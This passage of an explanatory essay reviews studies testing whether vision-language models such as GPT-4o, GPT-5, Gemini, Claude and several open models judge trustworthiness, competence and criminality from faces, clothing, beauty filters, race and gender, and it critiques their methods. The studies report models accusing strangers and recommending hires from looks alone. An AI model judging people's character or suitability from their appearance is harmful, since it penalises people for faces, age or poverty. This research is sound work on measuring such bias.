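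This is an ugly result, but it supports less than it first appears to. The question is comparative, and hardly anyone is a serial killer, so a model could consistently name the second person while putting the chance at practically zero for both. Lehr and colleagues also piloted a larger pool of accusations and kept the most extreme of those that GPT-4o would answer. They did not look for bias in the pilot answers before running the main study, so they can't have picked the questions on which the bias was largest. But the 68.70% covers only questions that GPT-4o had not refused in the pilot. It does not measure how often GPT-4o would refuse to accuse a stranger, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the model was "fully willing" to make such judgements.

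For favourable decisions, the researchers asked GPT-4o which person they should hire as president of a large Midwestern university, whose technology startup they should invest in, and who should manage their retirement portfolio. It recommended the more competent-looking person in 75.19% of trials. The model comes closer to acting on an impression here because it gives advice instead of describing someone.

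GPT-4o's judgements of competence did not always carry over to its advice. When two faces differed only slightly, it picked the expected one as more competent 70% of the time. When the same pairs were presented as candidates for a job or an investment, it chose the expected face 48% of the time, no better than chance. The candidates came without a CV or a business plan, so the experiment does not show how much a face would matter alongside a record of someone's work.

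### Monkey faces

The researchers also tested GPT-4o on faces that nobody had labelled for trustworthiness. They used photographs of ten rhesus macaques, five that people had rated as nice-looking and five as mean-looking. They paired each nice-looking monkey with each mean-looking one, and GPT-4o judged each of the 25 pairs six times. It chose the nice-looking monkey as the more trustworthy in 66% of trials.

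People do much better with such monkeys. The faces come from *Face-trait inferences show robust child–adult agreement* (Cogsdill and Banaji, 2015), which used the same arrangement of five against five. Adults made the expected choice in 86% of trials and children aged 3 to 13 in 81%. GPT-4o was less consistent than the children, though people had the easier task, because they were asked which monkey was "very nice" or "very mean", the terms earlier raters had used to sort the animals.

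Lehr and colleagues read the 66% as evidence that GPT-4o has "deeply encoded" the features that make a face look trustworthy. The result does support some carry-over from human faces to unfamiliar ones, but the test used only ten monkeys. A model that always chose two of the five nice monkeys and guessed whenever one of the other three appeared would score 70%. The monkeys' heads had also been cropped from larger photographs, so they may differ in lighting, angle or age as well as in the shape of the face. The result makes simple memorisation less likely, but it shows little more than that.

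### Three later models

The researchers then repeated two of the experiments, on competence and on jobs and investments, with OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three are reasoning models, meaning they can work through a problem in text before they answer. That could have led them to conclude that a face is no evidence of ability.

| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, 2 SD apart | Jobs and investments, all pairs | Jobs and investments, 2 SD apart |
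|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.83% | 70.00% | 75.19% | 48.33% |
| GPT-5 | 94.33% | 84.00% | 97.04% | 91.11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.67% | 87.00% | 87.04% | 76.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.00% | 78.50% | 89.41% | 69.49% |

On competence, GPT-5 and Gemini followed the scale significantly more closely than GPT-4o, and Claude followed it about as closely. On jobs and investments, all three were more consistent than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was the most consistent. They also lacked the caution GPT-4o had shown with similar-looking candidates. GPT-5 recommended the slightly more competent-looking person in 91% of these close cases, more often than it judged that person to be the more competent one.

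The study tested GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on competence, which is not a moral trait, but did not ask them who was more trustworthy or more likely to be a murderer. Its evidence about moral character therefore comes from GPT-4o alone. The later models might well have shown the same increase on trustworthiness, since a system that responds to finer differences in one set of faces can probably do so in another. They might also have refused the crime questions, as GPT-4o did with some accusations, and both guesses are easy to test.

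Lehr and colleagues note that the faces people rate as more competent also look more masculine. Some of the models' apparent preference for competent-looking people could therefore be a preference for masculine-looking people, which would make their choices of university president an indirect form of gender bias. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o associated men with male-dominated occupations but did not rate male applicants more highly when it gave hiring advice. They suspect that developers have trained models to be careful about gender and race, but not about the shape of a face.

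Tests with text show a similar gap. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still show bias in indirect ones. A question about two unnamed faces mentions no social group, so it may not resemble the questions developers used to train the model to be even-handed.

### Does GPT-4o exaggerate the human bias?

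Lehr and colleagues argue that GPT-4o shares a human bias and that, on competence, its bias is larger than people's. Their main evidence is an estimate that people given the same forced choices would pick the expected face 62.65% of the time, compared with 87.83% for GPT-4o.

They express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

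GPT-4o: 0.8783 / 0.1217 ≈ 7.22

People: 0.6265 / 0.3735 ≈ 1.68

Odds ratio: 7.22 / 1.68 ≈ 4.3

GPT-4o picks the expected face 87.83% of the time, compared with an estimated 62.65% for people. It picks that face about 1.4 times as often as people do, although its odds of picking it are about 4.3 times theirs. Odds ratios grow very fast when one of the rates nears 100%. For the pairs with the widest gap between faces, the rates are 98% and an estimated 64%, and the odds ratio is 27.6.

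The paper counts an odds ratio from 1.5 to 2.5 as a small effect, from 2.5 to 4 as medium, and above 4 as large. When the comparison is with chance, the second set of odds is 1. On this scale, GPT-4o's overall result is large for competence (7.2), medium for trustworthiness (2.7) and small for the crimes (2.2).

The weak link is the human figure, because nobody in the human study chose between two faces. Participants had rated the faces one at a time from 1 to 9, and the researchers converted these ratings into choices with Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, a formula from 1927. In its usual form it is

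P(A over B) = Φ((*m*_A − *m*_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

where *m* is a face's average rating, *s* is the spread of its ratings, and Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The more the ratings of each face scatter, the closer the predicted choice comes to 50%.

Some of that scatter probably comes from how raters use the scale, since some give nearly everyone a 7 and others nearly everyone a 4. These differences widen the spread of ratings but wouldn't affect a person's direct choice between two faces. If the calculation didn't remove them, it understates people's bias.

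Real human choices suggest that the 64% estimate was too low. Cogsdill and colleagues showed adults pairs of computer-generated faces that were 6 standard deviations apart, like the widest pairs shown to GPT-4o, and the adults picked the competent-looking face as "smart" 80% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because these faces came from a different competence scale and the two faces in each pair had different base identities. Still, using 80% as the human rate would lower the odds ratio for the widest pairs from 27.6 to about 12, leaving GPT-4o more consistent than people, but by much less.

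When the two faces differ that much in trustworthiness, GPT-4o has hardly any room to exaggerate human judgments. In the same study, children and adults together identified the trustworthy-looking face as nice, or the untrustworthy-looking one as mean, 93% of the time. GPT-4o's rate for trustworthiness was 97%. Lehr and colleagues restrict their claim to competence, the only trait for which they had comparable human ratings. A reader could easily extend the claim to moral character, but the best available comparison gives little support for doing so. On the monkey faces, GPT-4o was less consistent than people.

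To make the comparison with people more direct, the researchers also had GPT-4o rate faces one at a time. It gave 50 ratings, from 1 to 9, to each version of three of the ten base faces. A face's position on the competence scale explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but under 4% in people's. But this compares one respondent who answered 50 times with many people whose tastes differ, and the people's ratings would vary more for that reason alone. Comparing GPT-4o's average ratings with people's average ratings would be fairer.

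People often rated the faces at the top of the competence scale as less competent than faces nearer the middle, while GPT-4o's ratings kept rising all the way to the extreme. On these faces, GPT-4o therefore followed the direction that psychologists had calculated from human ratings more closely than human raters do. In the newer models, the effect weakened slightly at the extreme, as it does in people. Claude, for example, made the expected choice on competence in 96% of trials at 4 standard deviations and 92.5% at 6.

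Because neither method reproduces a human study exactly, Lehr and colleagues call the numbers "demonstrations rather than precise comparisons". They offer three possible explanations for a larger bias in models. Models may exaggerate patterns in their training data, as they do with some other human biases. They may apply the same cues more uniformly than people do. Or people may hide their real opinions from psychologists, in which case the model's answers would reflect those opinions more accurately than people's own answers do. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to give people and models the same pairs and the same question, then look at individual people as well as the average, because each person may be as consistent as GPT-4o even if people differ in the direction of their bias.

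### Did the forced choice create the answer?

In each trial of the main experiments, GPT-4o had to pick one of two faces and was instructed to rely on its instincts if uncertain. A sensible person given those instructions would also pick a face, but might think the exercise was meaningless.

There was also no right answer for the model to find, because the faces don't belong to real people. When the researchers later showed GPT-4o each face and asked where it came from, the model consistently recognised it as computer-generated. The question "Which of these two is more trustworthy?" can then only sensibly mean which one looks more trustworthy, and GPT-4o correctly predicted that impression. A model can't be wrong about the character of someone who doesn't exist, although Lehr and colleagues call such answers errors. GPT-4o's answers to the crime and hiring questions are harder to excuse in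 this way, because those questions ask about conduct and about what to do. Even there, a model could treat an obviously artificial face as part of a guessing game.

A forced choice cannot by itself determine the direction of the answers. If GPT-4o had found nothing in the faces relevant to the question, counterbalancing would have kept its score near 50%. It scored 97% on the pairs with the widest gap in trustworthiness, so it must connect those faces with trustworthiness in some way. The forced choice does not show how strong that connection is, since even a slight leaning can decide nearly every trial.

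The researchers answer this objection mainly with the single-face ratings, and for competence the answer is fairly good, because GPT-4o could have given every face a 5 but did not. However, they collected these ratings only for competence, using three of the ten base faces. They did not test whether GPT-4o would also give different trustworthiness ratings when shown one face at a time. They accept that others should repeat the experiments with different prompts, in more realistic settings and without the advice about instincts.

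Researchers could next add a third option, "a face cannot show this". If the model chose it nearly every time, users who ask an open question would probably be fairly safe from judgments of character based on looks, but any company whose software requires a ranking would still get one. Researchers would also need to check that the model wasn't just favouring the hint of a smile in the more trustworthy-looking faces.

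To check whether GPT-4o had memorised the test faces, the researchers also asked it where each face came from. It sometimes named software that could have produced the face, but never suggested that the picture came from research on trust or competence.

The paper strongly warns employers against using language models to select people. Its lead author, Steven Lehr, works for Cangrade, a company that provides hiring assessments and so has an interest in how employers see such tools. The authors have published their raw data and the transcripts of every conversation with the models, so anyone can check the count of the models' choices.

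### Real photographs and single faces

Kramer (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, paired photographs of real people whom human raters had scored high and low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness, and asked ChatGPT to choose between the two faces. According to Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, ChatGPT agreed with the human ratings in more than 85% of 360 pairs. It agreed almost completely on attractiveness and somewhat less on the other two traits, especially when the human ratings of the two faces were close.

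This result strengthens the case that GPT-4o's behaviour with morphed faces was not an artifact of computer graphics. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, whose files are not openly available online, so they were probably not in ChatGPT's training data. Everyone in them has a neutral expression and wears a grey T-shirt against a white background, so almost nothing but the face varies.

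Kramer's study also shows how much the choice of pairs can inflate a model's apparent agreement with people. ChatGPT and 63 people rated 40 of the faces singly for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the average human rating and at about 0.36 with those of individual raters. It had been almost perfect at judging attractiveness in pairs of hand-picked opposites, but its ratings of ordinary faces accounted for about 27% of the variation in people's average ratings. When ChatGPT rated the same faces again, its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.64, compared with an average of 0.74 for people who repeated the task. Kramer did not collect single-face ratings of trustworthiness, but there is no reason to expect closer agreement on that trait, since ChatGPT did worse on it in pairs.

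A model may rank faces as people do but score them differently. In a later study, four chatbots ranked faces well for beauty but gave them higher scores than people did (Dolan, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges*). Asking a model to choose between two faces can't reveal this difference.

Kramer also reports a halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities. For pairs in which ChatGPT had already judged one person more attractive, it also chose which of the two was more intelligent, sociable and confident. It favoured the more attractive person on at least one of these qualities in 92.5% of pairs, but random choices would do so in 87.5%. The rate for each quality separately would be better evidence. None of the three is a moral trait, so the finding doesn't show whether ChatGPT takes attractive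 people to be honest.

To look for racial bias, Kramer paired the highest-rated faces of one racial group with the lowest-rated faces of another. ChatGPT chose the higher-rated person in 58 of 60 pairs. This rules out a racial preference strong enough to override a very large difference in ratings. A weaker preference would show up only between faces that people rate about equally, and the test didn't include such pairs.

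*Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (2025) used principal components analysis to test whether multimodal models' judgements of traits from faces fall along the same two main dimensions as people's, valence and dominance.

The models' judgements closely matched both dimensions. Many models' judgements also had a third dimension, as did those of people in many regions of the world, but its meaning is still unclear.

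If the dimensions underlying a model's ratings match those underlying people's, traits are correlated in similar ways in both sets of ratings. The model and people can still disagree about which faces look trustworthy.

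## The effect of clothes, grooming, age and beauty

In the experiments described so far, researchers kept the faces as plain as they could. An ordinary photograph also shows a person's age, build, haircut, glasses and clothes. Two studies have measured how much such things change the judgments of open models, which anyone can download and run. One edited a single feature of a synthetic portrait at a time, and on average the models' answers about honesty and trustworthiness barely changed. The other applied a beauty filter to photographs of real people, and all seven models it tested then called the same people trustworthy more often.

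### One edit at a time

*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) started with 500 photorealistic faces from Google's image generator Imagen 4, covering three age groups, two genders, five ethnic groups and three builds. A second Google model produced about 50 versions of each face. Each version, called a counterfactual edit, changed one feature, such as hair colour, a beard or the style of dress, and kept the rest as constant as the software could manage. If a multimodal model's answer changes with the edit, the edited feature is the most likely cause.

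The team checked 90% of the roughly 25,000 pictures, found 98% of those satisfactory and regenerated the failures. For the test, they kept 34 edits that were easy to see and made sense for the person, which left 15,726 pictures. Six models with between about 4 and 14 billion parameters answered 25 either-or questions about each picture, including whether the person was wealthy or poor, competent or incompetent, honest or fraudulent, and trustworthy or untrustworthy.

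Kolli and colleagues told the model to go by visible appearance alone, said that no answer was correct or preferred, and asked which description was closer. This is more like asking for a first impression than for a claim about the person. They worded the forced-choice prompt to discourage refusals and discarded any answer that did not clearly pick an option, so their results cover only the cases in which a model clearly chose one.

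Each model answered each question 12 times per picture, with the options arranged in four ways and three different random seeds (numbers that fix the element of chance in a model's output). The preference score φ is the share of favourable answers:

φ = favourable answers / valid answers

The effect of an edit is the change in that score:

Δ = φ(edited picture) − φ(original picture)

In an invented example, a model calls a man honest in 9 of 12 answers, and in 6 of 12 after the software adds a tattoo. His score falls from 0.75 to 0.50, a shift of −0.25, which is a realistic size for a single shift. The models answered almost without randomness, so the three seeds probably agreed most of the time, and scores would then tend to move in steps of 0.25, or one arrangement out of four. On average, about 68% of the shifts were close to zero and 18% were 0.25 or larger, leaving about 14% in between.

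### Age, build and dress

Before any edit, age and build made the most difference. For each question, Kolli and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. For example, averages of 0.60 for young people, 0.55 for middle-aged people and 0.42 for elderly people would give a standard deviation of about 0.076. The actual figures, averaged over questions and models, were 0.075 for age, 0.069 for build, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. The models tended to give elderly and obese people the less favourable descriptions.

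This part of the study compares different synthetic people, so it lacks the control that the edits provide. Image generators also have their own stereotypes. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,200 generated faces and found that generators tend to link attractiveness with intelligence and trustworthiness. If Imagen also draws heavier people with duller skin or a slightly sadder mouth, a model that reacts to the mouth will seem to react to weight.

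Clothing edits raised scores the most (+0.046 averaged over all styles), followed by facial hair (+0.042), make-up and lipstick (+0.037) and glasses (+0.035). Hairstyle edits lowered scores by about 0.023, mostly because of messy hair, and blemishes lowered them by about 0.020, mostly because of acne. Hats, piercings and hair colour made almost no difference on average.

Kolli and colleagues report that about 15 features account for nearly 80% of the total shift, and conclude that a few cues drive most of the bias. The shift is concentrated, but less than those figures suggest, because the study tested only 34 features. Any 15 of them would account for 44% of the shift if all features mattered equally. Nine of the 34 are styles of dress, and together they appear to account for roughly three fifths of the total, based on the sum of the average shifts in the study's detailed results.

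Unlike the other edits, the clothing edits also change the framing, because the original portraits show only head and shoulders and a picture of an outfit has to show the whole body. Kolli and colleagues warn readers about this. The framing probably affects the scores, since even casual clothes raised them by about 0.047 and sportswear by about 0.045. These increases more likely come from showing a whole person standing upright than from the clothes themselves.

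Comparing the outfits with each other avoids the problem, since they all have the same framing. Relative to casual clothes, business clothes scored about 0.07 higher and worn or distressed clothes about 0.21 lower. Relative to the original portraits, the typical shift, ignoring direction, was 0.167 for worn clothes and 0.121 for formal ones. Worn clothes had the larger effect in both comparisons.

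Kolli and colleagues liken this to the negativity bias in human judgment, the tendency to give bad signs more weight than good ones. The limits of the scale could also produce it, because a person whom a model already describes favourably in 80% of answers can rise by at most 0.20 but can fall by 0.80. These limits might also explain why smart casual clothes raised the scores of elderly people by 0.173 and those of young people by only 0.082, and why business clothes raised the scores of obese people more (+0.167) than those of thin people (+0.094), since people who start lower have more room to rise. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare people who had the same score before the edit.

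Averages over groups can also hide effects. Multiple piercings lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011. A facial tattoo lowered young people's scores by 0.019 and raised elderly people's by 0.069. The 25 questions include "independent", "open-minded" and "confident", and an elderly person with a facial tattoo may well look all three, which could explain the increase.

### The near-zero result for honesty

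The size of the shift depended even more on the question than on the edit. Averaged over all edits, the score for "stylish" rose by 0.244 and the score for "wealthy" by 0.114. The average changes for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" were near zero.

The result for "stylish" is hardly a bias, because someone in evening wear is more stylishly dressed than someone in a torn jumper. The result for "wealthy" involves an inference, but one with some basis, because clothes cost money. Kolli and colleagues call the general pattern, in which models rely on appearance most when people associate the trait with appearance, semantic alignment bias.

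The near-zero averages for the moral traits show that smart clothes, beards and glasses don't generally make these models rate people as more honest. If they did, the average would have risen, as it did for wealth. But a signed average can also be near zero because a model's reactions to different edits cancel out. If a beard raises a man's honesty score by 0.25 and a tattoo lowers it by 0.25, the average shift is zero although both edits changed the score.

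Absolute shifts avoid this problem by ignoring the sign, and Kolli and colleagues report them by type of question. For Gemma 3, a Google model, the absolute shift averaged 0.109 on questions about wealth and appearance. In every model, the average for these questions was at least twice the average for the six interpersonal traits (honest, trustworthy, loyal, friendly, polite and loving). Gemma 3's absolute shift on those six was therefore at most about 0.055, or one answer in 18. The moral judgments did shift, but less than the others, even when the sign is ignored.

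How much the answers moved is less certain than these figures suggest, because Kolli and colleagues don't say whether they took the absolute value of each shift before averaging or of the average afterwards. If they did the latter, some shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out. This may matter for Gemma 3, since 30% of the shifts in its individual answers were 0.25 or larger. Only 5 of the 25 questions are about wealth and appearance, so even if every answer to those had moved that far, a third of the large shifts must have come from other questions, some of which may have been about honesty.

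The results for unedited faces also suggest that looks can affect moral judgments. In Pixtral, a 12-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, differences in build had a statistically significant effect on all 25 questions, including those about honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness, though the effects may be small.

Finally, none of the 34 edits changed the structure of the face, such as by lowering the eyebrows or turning up the mouth. The study therefore doesn't conflict with GPT-4o's strong preferences between morphed faces, which do differ in these ways. A model could ignore a jacket when it judges honesty and still react to lowered eyebrows.

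### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Two of the six models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, are successive generations of one family. Kolli and colleagues found that Gemma 4's shifts on wealth and appearance were 42% smaller than Gemma 3's, and its shifts on personality were up to 58% smaller. The share of shifts of 0.25 or more fell from 30% to 13%. The most sensitive questions were largely the same for both models (a correlation of 0.75), so Gemma 4 seems to follow a similar pattern to Gemma 3, with smaller shifts.

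Better training may explain Gemma 4's weaker effects, but a comparison of one model per generation can't confirm this. Model size also changed, since the Gemma 3 model has 12 billion parameters and the Gemma 4 model uses about 4 billion at a time. Kolli and colleagues write that larger models show weaker effects, but here the smaller model did. Gemma 4's shifts were also more uniform from face to face, and relative to that variation, its average shift was larger than Gemma 3's (0.54 standard deviations against 0.37).

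All six models are small by current standards, and the largest commercial ones might behave differently. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) offers a hint from a small pilot in which frontier models rated job candidates with pictures attached. The models could identify what a picture showed when asked, but they didn't consistently use that information in their hiring judgments. However, the pictures were deliberately unsuited to the task, and the paper treats the pilot as a technical check rather than evidence.

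### A beauty filter on real faces

Ideally, a test of the halo effect of good looks would make a person more attractive and change nothing else. Beauty filters, which millions of people use on their selfies, come fairly close.

In *Lookism*, Gulati, Lepri and Oliver (2024) describe preparing such pictures for a study with human raters. They ran photographs of 462 people from two research collections through a popular filter. Then 2,748 people, who did not know about the filter, each rated ten pictures, half of them filtered. The raters found nearly everyone more attractive with the filter and nobody less attractive.

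*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same three researchers and two others, used the same pictures to test seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. It had 91 either-or scenarios, of which 39 were about jobs, 41 about traits and 11 about circumstances such as wealth or place of residence. A typical prompt asked for a "best estimate" of whether the person in the picture was confident or insecure. This is closer to asking for a trait judgement than a question about visible appearance is, but again there was no "can't tell" option. The team excluded GPT-4, partly because the photographs' licences forbid sending them to such services and partly because its safeguards often blocked questions about a single face.

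The scoring is similar to that of the style edits, with 12 answers per picture and scenario. For each scenario, Gulati and colleagues tested whether the scores of the 462 filtered pictures differed from those of the 462 originals by more than chance would explain. Their abstract reports an effect in 86.2% of scenarios and a halo effect in 94.8% of the 33 scenarios that contrast a good trait with a bad one. The detailed results give 83.8% and 92.6%, which are the averages of the seven models' results.

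Even 92.6% slightly overstates the halo effect, because it includes four significant differences in which the models judged the filtered faces less favorably. Without those four, the models showed a halo effect in 210 of 231 cases (33 scenarios in each of seven models), or 91%.

The effect is widespread, at least among the traits tested. But Gulati and colleagues chose some of those traits, including "untrustworthy", because the words were close in meaning to "beautiful" or "ugly" and so were likely to show an attractiveness bias. The 91% figure therefore does not estimate the share of character traits in general that a beauty filter would affect.

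In all seven models, the filter changed judgments of women more than judgments of men. It generally had less effect on judgments of Asian and Black faces. Looks may affect the models' judgments of these groups less, or the filter may change their faces less or in ways the models don't associate with beauty.

### Trustworthiness and honesty

With 924 pictures per scenario, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the percentages above say little about size. The extended version of the paper gives the average scores for every trait and model. These are the scores for the two traits closest to moral character, before and after the filter:

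| Model | Trustworthy, original | Trustworthy, filtered | Honest, original | Honest, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Molmo | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Pixtral | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The filter raised trustworthiness scores in all seven models, by 0.08 to 0.31, and every difference was significant. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.79, which is about two more "trustworthy" answers out of twelve for the same person.

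Honesty scores rose by only 0.04 on average. The differences for Molmo and Qwen2 were not statistically significant, but DeepSeek's drop from 0.84 to 0.82 was, which shows that even a difference of 0.02 can be significant.

One can also convert the test results into a standard effect size. Gulati and colleagues used a test that ranks all 924 scores and checks whether one set of pictures tends to rank higher. Dividing its result, *H*, by the number of pictures minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that the filter accounts for:

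ε² = *H* / (*n* − 1)

For trustworthiness, this is 27% in Gemma 3 (250.84 / 923) and between 9% and 23% in the other models. For honesty, no model exceeds about 4%.

The filter made people look more trustworthy but hardly more honest, partly because of how the questions were worded. The alternative to "honest" was "sleazy", whereas the alternative to "trustworthy" was simply "untrustworthy". "Sleazy" suggests seediness more than dishonesty, and smooth skin and full lips may not make a person look less seedy. The models also rated few of the unfiltered people as sleazy, so honesty scores started at 0.77 on average and had less room to rise. Asking the models to choose between "honest" and "dishonest" would be a better test.

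The other moral traits are just as mixed. The choice of "friendly" over "hostile" rose by about 0.21 on average, "gentle" over "harsh" by 0.08, and "accepting" over "racist" by 0.04. Beauty had its largest effects on traits with little moral content. The choice of "confident" over "insecure" rose by 0.35, and "professional" over "amateur" by 0.30.

### Did beauty cause it?

The two pictures of a person differ in more than attractiveness, contrary to what Gulati and colleagues argue. According to their earlier paper, such filters alter the skin, eyes, lashes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips, and people also see filtered faces as younger. Younger people also got more favourable descriptions in the study of style edits, so some of the apparent halo effect could be an effect of age.

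Facial expression is a more serious rival explanation. Everyone in the photographs has a neutral face, yet the filter raised the average score for "happy" over "sad" from 0.13 to 0.34, with an increase in all seven models. The models may rate beautiful people as happier, as the halo effect predicts, or the filter may slightly lift the corners of the mouth or open the eyes. In the second case, a model that rates smile-like faces as more trustworthy, as people do, would give the filtered faces higher trust ratings even if beauty itself had no effect. Applying the filter to the skin alone, and then to the mouth and eyes alone, could show which explanation is right.

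This may also explain why trustworthiness rose with the filter but barely changed in the study of style edits. Both studies tested Pixtral, so the choice of models can't account for all of the difference. Unlike the style edits, the filter reshapes the face. It also pushes every face in the same direction, while the style edits ranged from evening wear to acne, so their effects partly cancelled out. The prompts differed too, and asking for a "best estimate" of a person's character may produce a larger effect than asking a question about appearance that has no right answer. Running the filtered photographs through the other study's prompt would show how much the wording matters.

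### Chosen and unchosen cues

Kolli and colleagues point out that the edits with the strongest effects mostly changed features people choose, such as clothing, and they cite psychological work finding that viewers weigh a cue differently when they think it is deliberate. Their own data only weakly support a contrast between chosen and unchosen features, because the clothing pictures have different framing and most of the unchosen features they edited were minor, such as freckles and moles. Acne, also unchosen, changed scores more than hats, piercings or hair dye did.

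Whether the models *should* give more weight to chosen cues is a separate matter. A cue is evidence for a trait if people who have the trait show the cue more often than people who lack it:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | trait) / P(cue | no trait)

Suppose that 20% of people are wealthy, and that 30% of the wealthy but only 10% of everyone else wear a business suit in their portrait. The odds that a random person is wealthy are 0.25. Suits are three times as common among the wealthy, so the odds for a person in a suit are 0.25 × 3, or 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. If honest and dishonest people wear suits equally often, seeing a suit doesn't change the odds that a person is honest.

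A choice of clothes can be informative because it reflects the person's tastes, means and plans. Clothes are direct evidence of style, fairly good evidence of some occupations and subcultures, and some evidence of wealth. They may reveal a little about personality. Kolli and colleagues cite a study in which people and computer models inferred traits from women's clothing about equally well, though this doesn't show that either did it very well.

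The argument fails for honesty, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to choose their clothes well. A fraudster who sells fake investments will dress like a banker. A cue stays informative despite this incentive if it is harder to display for people who lack the trait. Poor people find a good suit harder to afford than rich people do, but it costs liars and honest people the same.

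Software now lets people make many of these choices in a photograph with little effort or expense. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model acting as a recruiter picks one of two pictures of a job candidate and explains what would have made it choose the other. A second model uses this feedback to write better instructions for editing the photograph while keeping the candidate's identity unchanged. The suggested edits change clothing, accessories and setting. If applicants edit their photographs this way, a smart jacket in the picture is no longer evidence that the applicant owns one.

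Some cues that people don't choose, such as age, are still informative. Older adults are more likely to own their homes, so a model that takes grey hair as a sign of "home owner" rather than "renter" is using a real statistical link. Bone structure has no comparable link to honesty, since the correlation between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy is at best too weak to use on an individual. The useful test for any cue is therefore how often it goes with the trait in question, and knowing whether the person chose it only helps us guess how often that is.

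Whether people can choose how they look matters more for fairness. An employer may reasonably mark an applicant down for turning up to an interview unkempt, but not for having low eyebrows. However, people have limited control over many cues that look like choices. Worn clothing had the largest effect of any edit, and people mostly wear worn-out clothes because they can't afford new ones, so a model that rates them as less competent or responsible for it is penalising them for being poor.

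## Changing only race and gender in a photograph

Race and gender are harder to isolate than clothing because, in ordinary photographs, people of different races and genders also tend to differ in dress, posture and surroundings. If a model rates the women in a photo collection as friendlier than the men, it may be responding to their faces or to the classrooms and kitchens behind them. These possible causes vary together, so nobody can tell which produced the difference, a problem statisticians call confounding.

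Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured how much the objects and backgrounds in photographs affect tests for gender bias. They took four photo collections used in these tests and trained a small classifier to predict a person's gender from a list of the objects in the picture. It was right 71–81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then asked six vision-language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compared how often each model answered yes for men and for women. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed this gap by 20% on average in one model, LLaVA-OneVision. On one collection, slightly blurring the background changed it by 166%.

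Those percentages are relative to the original gap, so they look large when that gap is small. A gap that goes from 2 points in favour of men to 1 point in favour of women has changed by 150%. Still, if a slight blur can change the gap that much, the original figure was either very noisy or partly due to the background.

### Ten versions of one photograph

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the confounding by editing only the face. They started with 48 real photographs, eight each of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each, showing a woman and a man from each of five groups (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and White). They instructed it to keep the clothes, pose, background, lighting,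 expression and approximate age. The 480 pictures are called FOCUS, and the tests built on them are called REFLECT. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, has done the reverse in its *cultural counterfactuals*, which put the same person in different cultural settings.

The editing isolates race and gender well but imperfectly. The pictures changed about six times as much inside the face as outside it, but in 12% of the versions the person's expression differed from the usual one for that photograph, and the editor could adjust hairstyles where the new face required it. Stereotypes in the editor may also have influenced how it depicted, say, a Latino man. Chen and colleagues repeated one of their three tasks with an OpenAI editor on 12 of the photographs. Differences between groups appeared with both editors, but their direction was less stable. For example, GPT-5's salary guesses favoured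 the same racial groups in only half of the comparisons.

### Whom to ask for directions

In the first task, a model sees two versions of the same photograph and must choose which person seems to earn more, seems more educated, or would be more comfortable to approach on the street for directions. Chen and colleagues call the last "perceived safety". It is the closest REFLECT comes to a moral judgment, since it depends partly on whether a stranger seems likely to do harm. But it also depends on how strong and approachable the stranger looks, so someone could prefer to approach a woman without thinking her more honest.

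The prompt describes an academic study of stereotypes, and the model's task is to approximate how "people in society" might judge by appearance. Its answers are therefore mostly predictions of other people's impressions, although the safety question is about what "you" would feel.

Ten versions make 45 pairs per photograph, or 2,160 pairs per question. The researchers put each pair to the model twice, with the positions swapped, and kept it only if the model chose the same person both times. From the kept pairs they calculated a win rate:

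win rate of a group = kept pairs in which the model chose that group / kept pairs that include that group

For gender, they compared a man and a woman of the same race, so that a pair of men could not count as a win for men.

All four models with reported results favoured men on income and women on perceived safety. They agreed much less about race. For each model, Chen and colleagues ranked the 45 pairings of groups by how strongly the model preferred one side, then correlated the rankings between models. The correlations averaged 0.84 for income and 0.62 for safety, where the lowest was 0.49, between GPT-5 and Llama. The shared preference for women explains some of the agreement on safety, because 25 of the 45 pairings compared a man with a woman.

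The preferences also varied in strength. The table shows how often the favoured group won, averaged over the 45 pairings. A rate of 50% would mean no preference. In a "lopsided" pairing, one group won more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Income | Education | Perceived safety | Lopsided pairings on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% | 7% |
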